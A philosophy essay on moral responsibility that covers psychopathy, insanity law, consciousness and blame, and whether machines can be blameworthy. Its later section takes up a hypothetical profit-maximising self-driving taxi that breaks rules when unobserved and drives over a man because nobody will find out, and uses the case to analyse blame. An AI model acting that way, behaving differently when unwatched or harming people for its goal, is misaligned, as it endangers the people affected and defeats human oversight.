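Psychiatric disorders often excuse people in the same way as ordinary ignorance and compulsion. Jonathan Glover observes in *Psychiatric Disorder and the Reactive Attitudes* that pleas of ignorance and compulsion both defend a person's character, as Ada's plea about the sugar does. When dementia makes an easygoing man bad-tempered, his family can blame the illness because they remember what he was like before. This is much harder with a personality disorder, because the condition may have been there from the beginning, leaving no earlier character for comparison. A diagnosis of psychopathy seems to confirm the worst interpretation of what the person did.

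Psychopaths raise the same difficulty as Strawson's man without a moral sense. Dana Nelkin explains in *Psychopaths, Incorrigible Racists, and the Faces of Responsibility* (2015) that some psychopaths seem as blameworthy as anyone could be because they take pleasure in other people's pain, but that being unable to understand moral reasons is a complete excuse on many theories.

Gary Watson's distinction between two senses of responsibility, attributability and accountability, offers a solution. In *The Trouble with Psychopaths* (2011), he argues that psychopaths can act from real malice, so their cruelty is attributable to them. But he thinks they are not accountable for it, because they cannot recognise that other people have the standing to make demands on them. Shoemaker reaches a similar conclusion in *Responsibility from the Margins* (2015), arguing that psychopaths lack the empathy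 needed to take other people's interests seriously, so it is inappropriate to hold them accountable for disregarding those interests.

Nelkin is not satisfied with this division. In her theory, a person is responsible only if she can act for good reasons, so someone who lacks that ability is not blameworthy for failing to use it. Cruelty may also mean something different in a person who cannot grasp what is bad about suffering. A cat that plays with a mouse looks cruel, but few people think the cat has a vice.

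Talbert, by contrast, thinks that psychopaths can deserve resentment. He points out that a psychopath, unlike a cat, can weigh considerations and act on his conclusions. If the psychopath sees that an act will hurt someone and decides that this does not count against it, he has expressed contempt for that person. As with Potter, Talbert thinks the victim can resent this even if the wrongdoer could never have come to think otherwise.

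Levy's view that people can flout only requirements they grasp implies the opposite. A psychopath who cannot see another person's pain as a reason has missed that reason, as a colour-blind man misses the red in a traffic light. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether psychopaths consider other people's interests and dismiss them or never register them as relevant. In the experiments, the prisoners who could pick out the moral wrongs evidently knew that other people regard harm to victims as important. A man who knows that and dismisses it looks more like Talbert's psychopath than like someone colour-blind. But a colour-blind man also knows that other people see red, so the prisoners' knowledge does not settle the question.

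### How insanity law draws the line

Courts deciding which mental disorders excuse people from punishment have mostly looked for cognitive defects. In 1843, Daniel M'Naghten, a Scottish woodturner who believed that the governing party was persecuting him, shot and killed Edward Drummond, the British prime minister's private secretary. A jury acquitted him on grounds of insanity, and after a public outcry the House of Lords asked the judges to explain the law. They answered that a defendant must prove that a disease of the mind gave him such a defect of reason that he did not know what he was doing, or did not know that it was wrong.

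The judges also discussed people who kill because of a delusion, whom they would excuse only if the facts as the killer saw them would have justified the killing. If a man wrongly believes that someone is about to kill him and kills in supposed self-defence, they would acquit him. They would punish a man who kills in revenge because he wrongly believes that someone has damaged his reputation and fortune, since revenge would be a crime even if the belief were true.

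If Ben's belief about insults came from a disease and not from his elders, he might have a defence, depending on what "wrong" means. In *R v Windle* (1952), an English court decided that it means contrary to law. The defendant had given his suicidal wife a fatal dose of aspirin and told the police he supposed they would hang him for it. On that reading, a deluded Ben who knew that the law forbids murder would be guilty. But in the same year the High Court of Australia held that a defendant could be insane if he could not understand that his act was wrong by ordinary moral standards. The actual Ben has no defence under either rule, because he has no disease.

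The M'Naghten test does not excuse people who know that an act is wrong but cannot stop themselves. In *Parsons v. State* (1887), the Supreme Court of Alabama extended the defence to defendants who, because of a mental disease, had lost the power to choose between right and wrong. The American Law Institute combined the two ideas in its Model Penal Code of 1962. Under the Code, a defendant is not responsible if a mental disease or defect left him without substantial capacity either to appreciate that his conduct was wrong or to conform it to the law. These capacities are close to the two powers that Wallace requires for moral responsibility.

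"Appreciate" suggests more than knowing that other people disapprove, so the change of wording might have benefited psychopaths. But the Code excludes any abnormality that shows itself only in repeated criminal or antisocial conduct. Its drafters thus avoided deciding whether a lifelong lack of concern for others is an illness or simply bad character.

Many American jurisdictions adopted the Code's test before 1982, when a jury used a version of it to acquit John Hinckley, who had shot President Reagan. Two years later, Congress removed the part about self-control from the federal test. The American Psychiatric Association had supported this change because psychiatrists could not reliably distinguish an impulse that a person cannot resist from one that he does not resist. That difficulty concerns evidence in court and does not show that people who lack self-control deserve punishment. We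 therefore cannot simply infer a theory of blame from the law of insanity.

Kansas went further and abolished the separate defence of insanity. Since the 1990s, defendants there have been able to use mental illness to show that they lacked the intention a crime requires, but not to show that they were unable to tell right from wrong. James Kahler, who had killed his estranged wife, her grandmother and his two daughters, argued that this violated the United States Constitution. In *Kahler v. Kansas* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three.

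Justice Breyer, who dissented, imagined two men who each shoot someone during a psychotic episode. One thinks the victim is a dog. The other knows the victim is a person but thinks a dog has ordered him to kill her. Kansas would acquit the first man of murder, because he did not intend to kill a human being, and convict the second. Breyer saw no moral difference between them. Justice Kagan replied for the majority that lawyers and doctors have disagreed for centuries about how mental illness affects blame, and that the Constitution does not require the states to adopt a particular answer. She added that Kansas still allows the second man to raise his illness at sentencing, when a judge may reduce his punishment or send him to a hospital instead of a prison.

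## Whether blame requires a mind that can feel

Psychopaths may feel little guilt or sympathy, but they can still enjoy a meal, dread prison and feel pain when somebody hits them. Suppose that Cora has never been able to feel anything. She knows that cyanide kills, she puts getting the guest's house ahead of his life, and she can explain afterwards why she poisoned him.

Philosophers of mind usually define a zombie as an exact physical copy of a conscious person that behaves just as the person does but has no experiences. If such a copy is possible, consciousness must be something more than the physical body. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) applies the idea to ethics. A moral zombie would give to charity, betray its friends and apologise as people do, but without feeling pleasure, pain, sympathy or guilt. Véliz accepts that it could do great harm, as a hurricane can. But she denies that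 it could be a moral agent, so on her view nobody could properly blame it.

### Valuing, caring and shame

Véliz argues that a being acts for a moral reason only if something matters to it, and that nothing matters to a being that cannot feel. A machine without feelings might have a list of "values", each with a number for its importance, but it would not value anything on the list. She imagines a woman asking a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but Véliz doubts that it has responded to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. She thinks people need some experience of pleasure and pain to sympathise with someone in pain, though they need not have felt that kind of pain themselves. Someone who has never given birth can want to help a woman in labour.

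She calls her view Humean because Hume thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally. But Hume supports her view only partly, because people may hardly feel the calm desires that move them, which he said they mistake for reason.

Véliz adds that zombies cannot act from ill will, and she quotes Arpaly's account of ill will as responsiveness to "sinister reasons". That account does not mention feeling. An unfeeling Cora could apparently treat the guest's pain as a reason to choose a slower poison, unless Véliz is right that nothing can be a reason for a being without feelings. Her argument therefore depends on her claim that things can matter only to a being with feelings.

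Shoemaker's view of caring would support that claim. He thinks that caring about something means being disposed to have emotions that follow its fortunes. A mother who cares about her son is frightened when he falls ill and relieved when he recovers. On this definition, a being without emotions would be unable to care about anything. Véliz quotes Shoemaker's conclusion that its choices would be "flat and without salience", with all its options on an equal footing. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient, Elliot, who comes close to this. After surgery for a brain tumour, Elliot remained intelligent but felt very little, and he could spend a whole afternoon deciding how to sort some documents.

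Elliot's case suggests that human beings need emotion to make decisions, but other agents may not need it. A chess program ranks its moves without any emotion, so in one sense its options aren't equal. Shoemaker could reply that ranking is not caring. That seems right, but it leaves open whether a blameworthy agent has to care in Shoemaker's emotional sense or only want some things more than others.

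Other arguments start from the purpose of blame. Kenneth Himma argued in 2009 that it makes sense to praise or blame only beings that can have conscious states such as pride and shame. Robert Sparrow had made a similar point about military robots in 2007. He thought that holding someone responsible means regarding them as a fit target for punishment or reward, and he could not see how anyone would punish a machine.

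*Can Autonomous Agents Without Phenomenal Consciousness Be Morally Responsible?* (Bernáth, 2021) supports Sparrow with an example. A woman who has done something wrong tells her accuser that he has good reason to be angry, that she should have acted differently and that she will do better, but that she feels no shame. Bernáth thinks the accuser would wonder whether there was any point in blaming her, because he could simply have explained what was wrong with her action. If she had done something evil, he would stay angry and want her to feel worse.

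The last part of the example seems to work against Bernáth. Someone who stays angry with the woman and wants her to feel worse presumably thinks she deserves to. Her lack of shame keeps his blame from having the effect he wants, but it does not show that he is wrong to blame her.

Sparrow's argument is more convincing about accountability, because a sanction that cannot hurt anyone hardly seems like a sanction. A court could still take the house away from an unfeeling Cora, and she would lose what she killed for. Véliz would not call that punishment, since she thinks nobody can punish a being that values nothing. But people could still judge Cora callous and disapprove of what she did, and Altehenger and colleagues count that as blame. Neither Himma nor Sparrow gives a reason to think that this judgment requires her to feel anything in return.

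### Semler's four capacities

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) imagines engineers who want to build a robot that is a moral agent but have no way to make it conscious. She thinks they could succeed in principle, even if the robot lacked phenomenal consciousness, which includes every kind of experience, not just pleasure and pain. The robot would still need access consciousness, which means that its reasoning and memory could use the information it holds. Semler argues that four capacities a moral agent plausibly needs can each exist without experience.

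One is the capacity to act. On the standard theory, something a person does is an intentional action if beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Semler thinks people often have these states without feeling anything. Her friend Kaitlyn believes Switzerland is a country, and acts on that when she packs her passport for Zurich, but believing it doesn't feel like anything. Intentions are mostly plans. Desires are more controversial, because some philosophers define them in terms of pleasure.

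A moral agent also needs moral concepts, which toddlers lack even though they can act. For Semler, someone has a concept if she can use it accurately and flexibly. People can have the concept of sandpaper without having touched any. The concept of pain seems more closely tied to experience, but Semler points out that people also think about pain without feeling it, as when somebody else is hurt. A robot could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that pain changes how they behave, and that causing it is bad.

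Raffaele Rodogno objects that people fully grasp wrongness only through moral emotions. He compares a being without them to a blind woman who has a device that identifies the colour of whatever she touches. She could call the right things red, but she couldn't grasp how colours affect people's moods, because that depends on what the colours look like. Semler replies that the woman could still learn that blue calms people, and even why. In any case, it would be odd to say she has no concept of red. This is a good answer about concepts, but it leaves open how well the woman understands colour.

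In Semler's account, responsiveness to moral reasons has three parts. She imagines Aleks choosing between a quick route home that would injure a bystander and a slower one that would injure nobody. He has to notice that the injury is morally relevant, treat it as a reason against the quick route, and be able to change his plans because of it. Véliz thinks an agent can do this only if it feels the pull of the reason. But people sometimes do what they think is right despite their feelings, and fear or self-interest can make them decide badly. Semler says that if we discovered that someone's feelings had played no part in her long series of flexible moral decisions, we would not conclude that she had been unresponsive to reasons.

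### Understanding without experience

Someone could respond to moral reasons by following a rulebook without understanding it, so Semler treats moral understanding as a separate capacity, using the philosopher Alison Hills's account of it. Suppose it is wrong to poison a guest because it would deprive him of the rest of his life. A person who understands this can follow someone else's explanation and give it in her own words. She can work out from the reason that the act is wrong, and can identify the right reason when told that the act is wrong. She can also do both in similar cases, such as cutting a climber's rope. Semler argues that none of these abilities requires conscious experience, because they are all abilities to reason and apply concepts.

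One objection is that understanding also requires empathy. Elisa Aaltola distinguishes cognitive empathy, which means representing what another person feels, from affective empathy, which means sharing the feeling. She thinks psychopaths have good cognitive empathy but poor affective empathy, autistic people have the reverse, and moral agency therefore depends on affective empathy. Semler replies that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly. If they are not moral agents, the reason may be poor rational self-control rather than a lack of affective empathy. The evidence on what psychopaths understand is too mixed to decide between these explanations.

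Semler also argues that people do not understand others' suffering simply by generalising from their own. Someone who has sometimes been sad cannot claim on that basis to understand depression. A man can understand why it matters how his colleagues treat women, although he has never been a woman at work. People can understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, even though nobody can imagine what that suffering is like.

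But everyone in these examples has felt something, and Véliz requires only some experience of pleasure and pain. The octopus example may support her view. People don't know exactly what an octopus's suffering is like, but they know from their own experience that suffering is bad to undergo, and this may be why they think the octopus's suffering matters. Semler admits that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim is partly speculative. She thinks her opponents still have to explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough, and how having felt some pain would help anyone understand the rest of morality.

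Frank Jackson's story about Mary the colour scientist suggests an answer to the first request. Mary knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Many people think that when she first sees red, she learns what it looks like. This would make little difference to her work, but how pain feels is surely a large part of why it is bad. A being that had never felt anything could learn from other people that pain is bad, much as Mary could learn from them that a sunset is beautiful, but it would be missing the main reason.

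It is harder to see why understanding the rest of morality would require having felt pain. A painless poison would still have taken the guest's life, and a thief wrongs someone who never notices the loss. It is also not clear that an agent must fully understand why an act is bad to deserve blame for it. A few people are born unable to feel physical pain. If one of them broke another person's arm, knowing that it would cause agony, the fact that he had never felt pain would hardly excuse him. He has presumably felt fear and grief, so he is not a perfect test, but his case suggests that knowing an act will do serious harm can be enough to deserve blame.

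Semler ends her discussion of understanding with a zombie that has harmed someone. It can say why it acted and why the act was wrong, and it may offer the victim compensation. She sees no reason to deny that it is responsible just because it doesn't know what being harmed feels like. This zombie is much like Bernáth's woman who admits her fault without shame, but Semler and Bernáth draw opposite conclusions. Semler's test is whether the agent knew what it was doing and why it was wrong, and Bernáth's is whether blame could affect it.

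Semler's argument about motivation is weaker. She argues that if only feelings could move people to act morally, everyone would help others in order to feel good, which most philosophers deny. But sympathy can make someone want another person to be better off without being a reward she is trying to get. So feelings might be necessary for moral motivation even if nobody acts in order to have them. Semler's better reply is that an agent without feelings could still want others to do well, though that depends on what wanting is.

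She does not claim that such agents exist. In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), she argues that current AI systems lack the mental states that intentional action requires. She also thinks that a moral agent without consciousness could not play certain roles in the moral community.

### Companies and artificial persons

People already blame some agents that probably have no feelings of their own, such as oil companies. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge its options, and controls which one it takes. Feeling is not among these conditions. List has since argued that organisations are unlikely to be conscious, and has compared them with AI systems because both can be non-human agents with their own goals.

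An example from Pettit makes it difficult to say that when we blame a company, we really blame the people in it. Three workers who own a firm have to decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They vote separately on whether the danger is serious, whether the device would work, and whether they could bear the loss of pay. Each worker votes no on a different question, so each is against buying the device. But every question gets two yes votes out of three, and if the firm follows those votes, it buys the device. In the same way, a company could reach a harmful decision that none of its members favoured.

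Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argued in 2017 that a company can have an equivalent of guilt, a state that leads it to admit fault, make amends and change its practices. If they are right, Himma's requirement may concern the effects of shame rather than the feeling.

Semler points out that although companies aren't conscious, their members are, and a company may be a moral agent only because of them. An oil company can recognise that a spill is a disaster because people who work there can. So the example of companies may show that a blameworthy agent doesn't need feelings of its own, but it does not show that such an agent could exist without depending on anyone's feelings.

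Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue in *Artificial Persons* that an agent can have both of John Rawls's two moral powers without being sentient. Rawls, an American philosopher, said that citizens count as free and equal persons because they have these powers. One is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand, apply and act from fair principles for living together. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, meaning a view of what would make one's life worthwhile. An artist can devote her life to her work without caring whether it makes her happy, so a conception of the good does not have to be about feelings.

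Rawls's phrase "act from" is harder for them to account for, because it means more than behaving as the principles require. They think Rawls added it to rule out citizens who are fair only while it suits them. The test, they say, is whether an agent would keep to the principles even when it could gain by breaking them, which depends on how stable its dispositions are. But stability alone does not show that someone has the right motive. If Aquinas's man who avoids sin only from fear of hell never stopped being afraid, he would keep to fair principles very reliably without caring about fairness.

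Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think current AI systems have the two powers, but they describe systems that can reason about unfamiliar moral cases and govern their behaviour by long statements of values. This makes some of Véliz's 2021 examples look dated, such as her claim that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons. Her case now has to rest on software's lack of feeling rather than on what it cannot do.

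*Artificial Persons* is about political standing, and its conclusion may not apply to blame. Rawls wanted an idea of the person that citizens could share even if they disagreed about religion and the nature of the mind. That may be a good reason to leave sentience out of the rules for citizenship, but anyone asking whether an unfeeling agent deserves blame has to take sides on such questions.

### The Extension Argument

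Bernáth thinks that most philosophers who would hold unconscious machines morally responsible rely on what he calls the Extension Argument. He finds complete versions of it in the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the legal theorist Jaap Hage:

1. Highly developed unconscious agents and adult human beings do not differ in any way that matters for moral responsibility.
2. If they do not differ in this way, people should decide whether to hold either of them responsible by considering the overall results of doing so.
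3. It could turn out that holding unconscious agents responsible would have good results overall.
4. If holding a certain kind of being responsible has good results overall, beings of that kind are responsible.

It follows that unconscious agents could be morally responsible. Hage supports the first premise by arguing that physical causes explain everything people do, so conscious experience as such has no effect on behaviour. If so, it can hardly be what makes humans responsible. Dennett supports the other premises by arguing that people take fewer risks with their characters when they know others will hold them responsible. Hage thinks a sufficiently advanced program could take its own responsibility into account in the same way.

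Bernáth objects that the argument is inconsistent about which moral convictions to trust. Most people think consciousness matters for responsibility, and Hage sets this conviction aside on scientific grounds. But premises 2 and 4 also rest on moral convictions, which no experiment supports and which fewer people share. Premise 4 seems especially doubtful, because when we want to find out whether a man is responsible for a fire, we ask what he did and knew before it started, not whether the town would benefit from blaming him.

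Bernáth also doubts that science has shown consciousness to have no effects. When people hit a finger with a hammer, it seems obvious to them that the pain makes them pull their hand away. Physics gives no more reason to believe that pain exists than to believe that it moves the hand. If Hage trusts his own experience that pain exists, he needs a reason to distrust his experience that it moves his hand. If he denies that pain and pleasure exist, he loses the most obvious way of telling good results from bad ones. Finally, nobody knows how to predict the overall results of such a large change in moral practice. Philosophers cannot even agree whether holding human beings responsible does more good than harm.

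These objections are strong against Hage and Dennett. They don't affect Semler, List or Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, who argue that an agent could have the capacities on which responsibility or personhood depends, not that it is responsible because treating it as responsible would be useful. Véliz herself relies partly on results when she warns that if people start blaming algorithms, the human beings who design and use them will escape blame. The warning is sensible advice about how to treat algorithms, but it cannot show that an algorithm is not to blame. More than one agent can be to blame for the same harm, as when two people plan a robbery together.

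### What it takes to want something

Arpaly and Schroeder base blame on what an agent wants or fails to want. Whether they can blame a Cora who feels nothing therefore depends on whether she can have desires, and philosophers have several theories of what a desire is.

Robert Stalnaker and Michael Smith defend a theory on which wanting something means, roughly, being disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. On this theory, Cora wants the house because she would use cyanide if she thought it would get her the house, or a forged will if she thought that would work better. She could have this disposition without feeling anything. Critics think the theory counts too much as desire. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he sees, though he doesn't want to hear music or news and sees nothing good about a radio being on. He has the disposition, but it seems strange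 to say he wants radios to be on.

Ruth Millikan and David Papineau explain desires by their functions, and their theory does not require feelings either. The function of the heart is to pump blood, because pumping blood is how hearts helped our ancestors to survive. A desire for food is a state whose function is to get the creature to eat. People can also give things functions by design, as a clockmaker does. An advantage of the theory is that a woman too depressed to telephone her friends can still want to see them, because something can have a function that it fails to perform. A difficulty is that functions depend on history. If lightning struck a swamp and by chance produced an exact copy of Cora, the copy would have no history and so no desires, even if it went straight to the kitchen to look for cyanide.

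Timothy Schroeder, in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), identifies desire with a kind of learning. On his theory, Cora wants the house if her mind treats getting it as a reward. This means that representing the house as hers helps to produce a signal that strengthens whatever behaviour led to it. In humans, the dopamine system carries this signal, and desires normally lead to action and pleasure, but Schroeder regards action and pleasure as effects of the desire. Arpaly and Schroeder use this theory in their account of blame.

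Some evidence supports separating desire from pleasure. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson found that rats stopped looking for food after losing almost all their dopamine, but still made the usual facial signs of enjoyment when someone put sugar in their mouths. So on Schroeder's theory an agent could have ill will without ever feeling anything, as long as it learned from rewards in the right way.

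Other philosophers define desire as a disposition to feel. To want the sun to shine is to be disposed to feel pleased if it seems to be shining and disappointed if it doesn't. Galen Strawson described imaginary creatures called Weather Watchers, who are rooted to the ground and have no disposition to act. They still hope for sunshine and are delighted when it comes. If they really want it, desire does not require a disposition to act. But it doesn't follow that desire requires feeling, because creatures that act without feeling might have desires too.

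Semler repeats an objection of Schroeder's to theories of this kind. If getting what we want causes pleasure, then the pleasure must be separate from the desire, because a cause is separate from its effect. This objection works against theories that equate desire with pleasure, but less well against theories that treat desire as a disposition, since a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. Semler also mentions Thea, who wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard and feels nothing in particular about it. But Thea would probably be annoyed if the marker turned out to be dry, which is enough for a defender of the dispositional theory.

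Only this last theory makes desire depend on experience, and under it an unfeeling Cora would be entirely blameless. She could not want anything, so she could not have ill will. She would lack concern for the guest, but that is not enough for blame, since a falling rock lacks concern too. When Travis drove over the man in the lane, he had a reason to drive on because he wanted money. Without any desires, Cora would have no reason to do anything, so Arpaly and Schroeder could not say that the poisoning expressed her indifference.

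All four theories have counterexamples. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are right that the theory about feeling is one controversial view among several, so anyone arguing that blame requires sentience cannot take it for granted.

### Whom people blame

Psychologists have studied whether ordinary people connect blame with feeling. In 2007, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner published results from about 2,400 online surveys. Participants compared 13 characters, including a baby, a frog, a dead woman, a robot, God and themselves, on 18 mental capacities. The answers fell into two main groups, which the researchers called "experience" (capacities such as hunger, fear, pain and joy) and "agency" (capacities such as memory, planning and self-control).

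People also said which characters would deserve more punishment if they had caused a death. These judgments correlated at 0.82 with perceived agency but only 0.22 with perceived experience. When people said which characters it would be more painful to harm, the correlations were 0.26 for agency and 0.85 for experience. People seemed to link responsibility to thinking and planning, and protection from harm to feeling.

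The result is less clear than it looks. The correlations cover only 13 characters. "Agency" also included the ability to tell right from wrong, so it unsurprisingly correlated with deserving punishment. Desire belonged to the "experience" group, along with pain and joy, which suggests that many people think of wanting as something felt.

In 2017, Kara Weisman, Carol Dweck and Ellen Markman asked people more directly which mental capacities go together. They found three groups instead of two. One group combined emotions such as pride and guilt with self-restraint and telling right from wrong, so people may not separate moral capacities from feelings as sharply as the earlier study suggested.

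In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) compared blame for a person, a company and a robot. They recruited 614 Americans online and kept 513 after excluding those who failed an attention check or answered too quickly. Each participant read one of 12 versions of a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that could "take his own decisions". Jarvis either knew about the pollution or didn't. Either a dry season made many people ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody was harmed.

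Participants rated on seven-point scales how wrong Jarvis's action was and how much blame he deserved. Jarvis's knowledge made by far the largest difference. It accounted for about 22 per cent of the variation in blame that the other factors left unexplained, while the kind of agent accounted for about 4 per cent. The kind of agent made no significant overall difference to how wrong people thought the action was. People were about as willing to say the robot knew about the pollution as to say the person or the company did. Stuart and Kneer also offered weaker wordings, such as "had information", but participants did not prefer them for the robot.

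The robot received less blame than the person or the company when people fell ill. Oddly, it also received less blame in that case than when nobody was harmed, though this difference was only just significant when the robot knew about the pollution and not quite significant when it didn't. Stuart and Kneer suspect that when real harm occurs, people look for a human who is responsible for what the robot did. The study used a single story, with about 43 people reading each version, so other researchers would need to repeat the result before anyone relied on it. Bertram Malle and colleagues reported in 2019 that people blame robots more than humans for certain harmful decisions, but Stuart and Kneer did not find this.

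Stuart and Kneer did not ask whether participants thought the robot could feel anything. Some may have imagined a science-fiction robot with feelings as well as knowledge. The study therefore shows that people will blame a robot in a story, but not that they will blame something they believe cannot feel.

Like Cushman's result, even a clearer one would show what people think, not whether they are right. Stuart and Kneer accept that people who attribute minds to machines may be mistaken. Véliz could say that participants carried over a habit from human cases, in which a person who plans can also feel. Semler could say the same about people who refuse to blame a robot, since they have never met an agent that could reason about morality without feeling anything.

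Bernáth notes that someone who follows Peter Strawson might hold that a community's practice of blaming settles who is responsible. On this view, if people came to blame unconscious machines spontaneously, the machines would be responsible. But Bernáth suspects that people cannot take this attitude towards something without also regarding it as conscious. If he is right, people who blamed machines in this way would also believe, rightly or wrongly, that the machines could feel.

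## Whether a machine with the wrong goal is blameworthy

Altehenger and colleagues argue that some machines can be blameworthy even if they feel nothing. They begin by comparing a self-driving taxi with Travis, the taxi driver who runs over a man lying in a lane because stopping would cost him money.

The main goal of the taxi, Tesber, is to maximise profit on the road. It has learned that obeying traffic rules usually serves this goal, but that breaking them is faster when nobody is watching. One dark night it detects a man lying in a long, narrow lane. It can't drive around him, and stopping or turning back would delay it significantly. Its passengers are deep in conversation and nobody else is about. Tesber infers that driving over the man is the most efficient option and that nobody will find out, so it drives on.

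Travis is to blame because he doesn't care whether the man lives. Tesber doesn't seem to care either, so anyone who blames only Travis has to find a difference between them. The difference may be that Travis really is indifferent, while people call Tesber indifferent only figuratively, as they might call the sea cruel. Altehenger and colleagues try to show that Tesber is literally indifferent. They adopt Arpaly and Schroeder's principle that not caring about something means having no intrinsic desire for it. They argue that Tesber has desires, that it lacks the one that would have saved the man, and that this lack explains what it did.

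### Explaining an act by a missing desire

To be blameworthy, Tesber must have some desires, since a falling rock also lacks concern for people and isn't blameworthy. Most theories of desire seem to allow that it does. On the reward theory, which Arpaly and Schroeder hold, Tesber wants profit if representing a profit produces a signal that strengthens whatever led to it. A critic could object that a belief must be able to shape what its owner says, so Tesber has no beliefs, and that without beliefs it can't have desires. Altehenger and colleagues reply that this rule would also deny desires to babies, most animals and some people who have lost the use of language. That is a good answer to this rule. They also claim, without arguing for it, that any theory broad enough to include babies and animals will include Tesber.

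In the story, Tesber wants only profit. It has no desire for what is right, or even a desire that would count as partial good will, such as a desire to relieve suffering or to avoid killing people. These are stipulations of the story, so they don't show that any real taxi has such narrow goals.

It is harder to show that the missing desire explains the killing. Tesber would have stopped if it had wanted strongly enough not to kill anyone, but that isn't enough to make the missing desire an explanation. In an example from Arpaly and Schroeder, a farmer's crops fail. They would have survived if aliens had brought eternal life to every creature on Earth, but people would explain the failure by the lack of rain, not the absence of aliens. Arpaly and Schroeder's reason is that a missing cause has to make a difference in nearby possible worlds, which are ways things could have gone if little had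 been different. There are nearby worlds in which it rains and the crops survive, but none in which aliens make everything immortal.

Altehenger and colleagues think Tesber's missing desire is like the missing rain. A programmer could easily have given Tesber a desire not to kill people, or it could have learned one in a different environment, and it would then have stopped or turned round. They conclude that the missing desire explains why Tesber drove on, and that Tesber is therefore blameworthy.

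This argument has a small gap. The condition about nearby worlds is only one necessary condition for explaining something by an absence, and Altehenger and colleagues leave the full account to specialists in causation. So Tesber could meet it without the missing desire explaining anything. This hardly matters in the original story, where it is natural to say that Tesber killed the man because it gave no weight to his life.

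The same principle applies to other machines. A healthcare robot that relieves a patient's pain because it wants to relieve suffering shows partial good will. A combat drone whose only desire in combat is to kill people, whether or not they are legitimate targets, shows ill will. That desire directly explains its killings, so there is no need to explain them by a desire the drone lacks.

### Taxis that drive on for different reasons

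Made-up numbers can illustrate how the desire view separates a bad goal from a bad sensor. Suppose a taxi loses 5 units by stopping, and stops only if it expects to lose more by driving on. The expected loss from driving on is the weight it gives to a death multiplied by its estimate of the chance that someone is in the road.

The first taxi gives a death no weight. Even if it puts the chance of a man in the road at 1, its expected loss from driving on is 0, so it drives on. The second taxi gives a death a weight of 1,000, but its faulty sensor puts the chance of a man in the road at 0.001. Its expected loss from driving on is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, which is less than 5, so it drives on too.

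The man dies in both cases, but the desire view blames only the first taxi, which no information would have stopped. The second taxi would have stopped if its sensor had put the chance above 0.005. It is in the same position as Ada, who thought the cyanide was sugar.

A third taxi has a perfect sensor and gives a death a weight of 4. It knows that the man is there, expects to lose 4, and drives on. The principle still applies to this taxi, even though it has a desire not to kill people, because Altehenger and colleagues specify that the missing desire is a sufficiently strong one. The taxi is to blame for lacking a desire that strong.

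The faulty sensor fully excuses the second taxi only if the taxi also cares enough about human life. It gives a death a weight of 1,000, only 200 times the loss from a stop, so it would rather kill someone for certain than make 201 stops. Few people would call that a proper regard for life. If a decent driver would give a death a weight of 1,000,000, then a decent taxi with the same faulty sensor would have calculated an expected loss of 1,000 and stopped.

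How much an agent cares can also affect how carefully it looks. Suppose the second taxi could slow down and get a perfect view, at a loss of 0.5 units. It would lose another 5 by stopping in one case out of a thousand, so its expected loss from looking would be 0.505. Its expected loss from driving on is 1, so it would look. The first taxi would never accept any loss in order to look. So, as Arpaly's remarks on noticing suggest, "I didn't see him" is a weaker excuse from someone who had no interest in seeing him.

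In 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Accountability Case Study 1* (2025) attributes her death to sensors and software that failed to detect her. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the system had registered something 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, and that its design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The car resembles the second taxi, because giving more weight to pedestrians' lives would not have helped while it failed to recognise one. But the people who designed it had not allowed for such pedestrians, and may have cared too little about them.

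### Concern that shows in a threshold

The second taxi stops at any chance above 0.005, so an observer who knew how much weight it gives a stop could work out that it gives a death a weight of 1,000. Babic and Johnson King (2023), in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, use a similar connection between weights and thresholds to explain when an algorithm is unfair. They think fairness depends on how much a decision-maker cares about people from different groups relative to one another, rather than on the outcomes for each group. How much the decision-maker cares about avoiding each kind of error determines how sure it has to be before it acts.

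For example, suppose that a lending program counts a loan that goes bad as a loss of 4 and the refusal of a good borrower as a loss of 1. It should then lend only to people whose chance of repaying is above 0.8. If it counts refusing a good borrower from another group as a loss of 4, it should lend to people in that group whenever the chance is above 0.5. Applicants from the first group have to meet a higher standard because the program gives less weight to wrongly refusing them. (These numbers are also only an illustration.)

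According to Altehenger and colleagues, Babic and Johnson King don't think Arpaly and Schroeder's theory applies to decision-making algorithms of this kind. Babic and Johnson King say instead that such algorithms can tend to treat some things as mattering more than others, and that people can fittingly resent the result. So they require less for something to count as caring than Altehenger and colleagues do, but claim that this caring justifies a stronger reaction.

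A threshold alone probably cannot justify resentment. A thermostat has one, and a lending program may only compare a score with a number that someone at the bank typed in. In that case, the unequal concern seems to be the bank's. The idea is more plausible for a machine like the second taxi, which works out when to stop from the weight it gives to a death and would adjust if stopping had fewer drawbacks.

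### Machines that could easily have been different

The condition about nearby worlds makes blame depend on facts outside the machine. Two firms might build identical profit-seeking taxis. At the first firm, an engineer meant to add a penalty for hitting people and forgot. The second firm's owners care only about money and would never have allowed such a penalty. If the engineer had remembered, the first taxi would have wanted not to kill anyone, so that world is very near. The second taxi would have wanted this only if its owners had been quite different people. If that world is too far away, the second taxi is not to blame, although it has the same goal as the first and does the same thing. It is strange for a machine to be less blameworthy because its makers were more ruthless.

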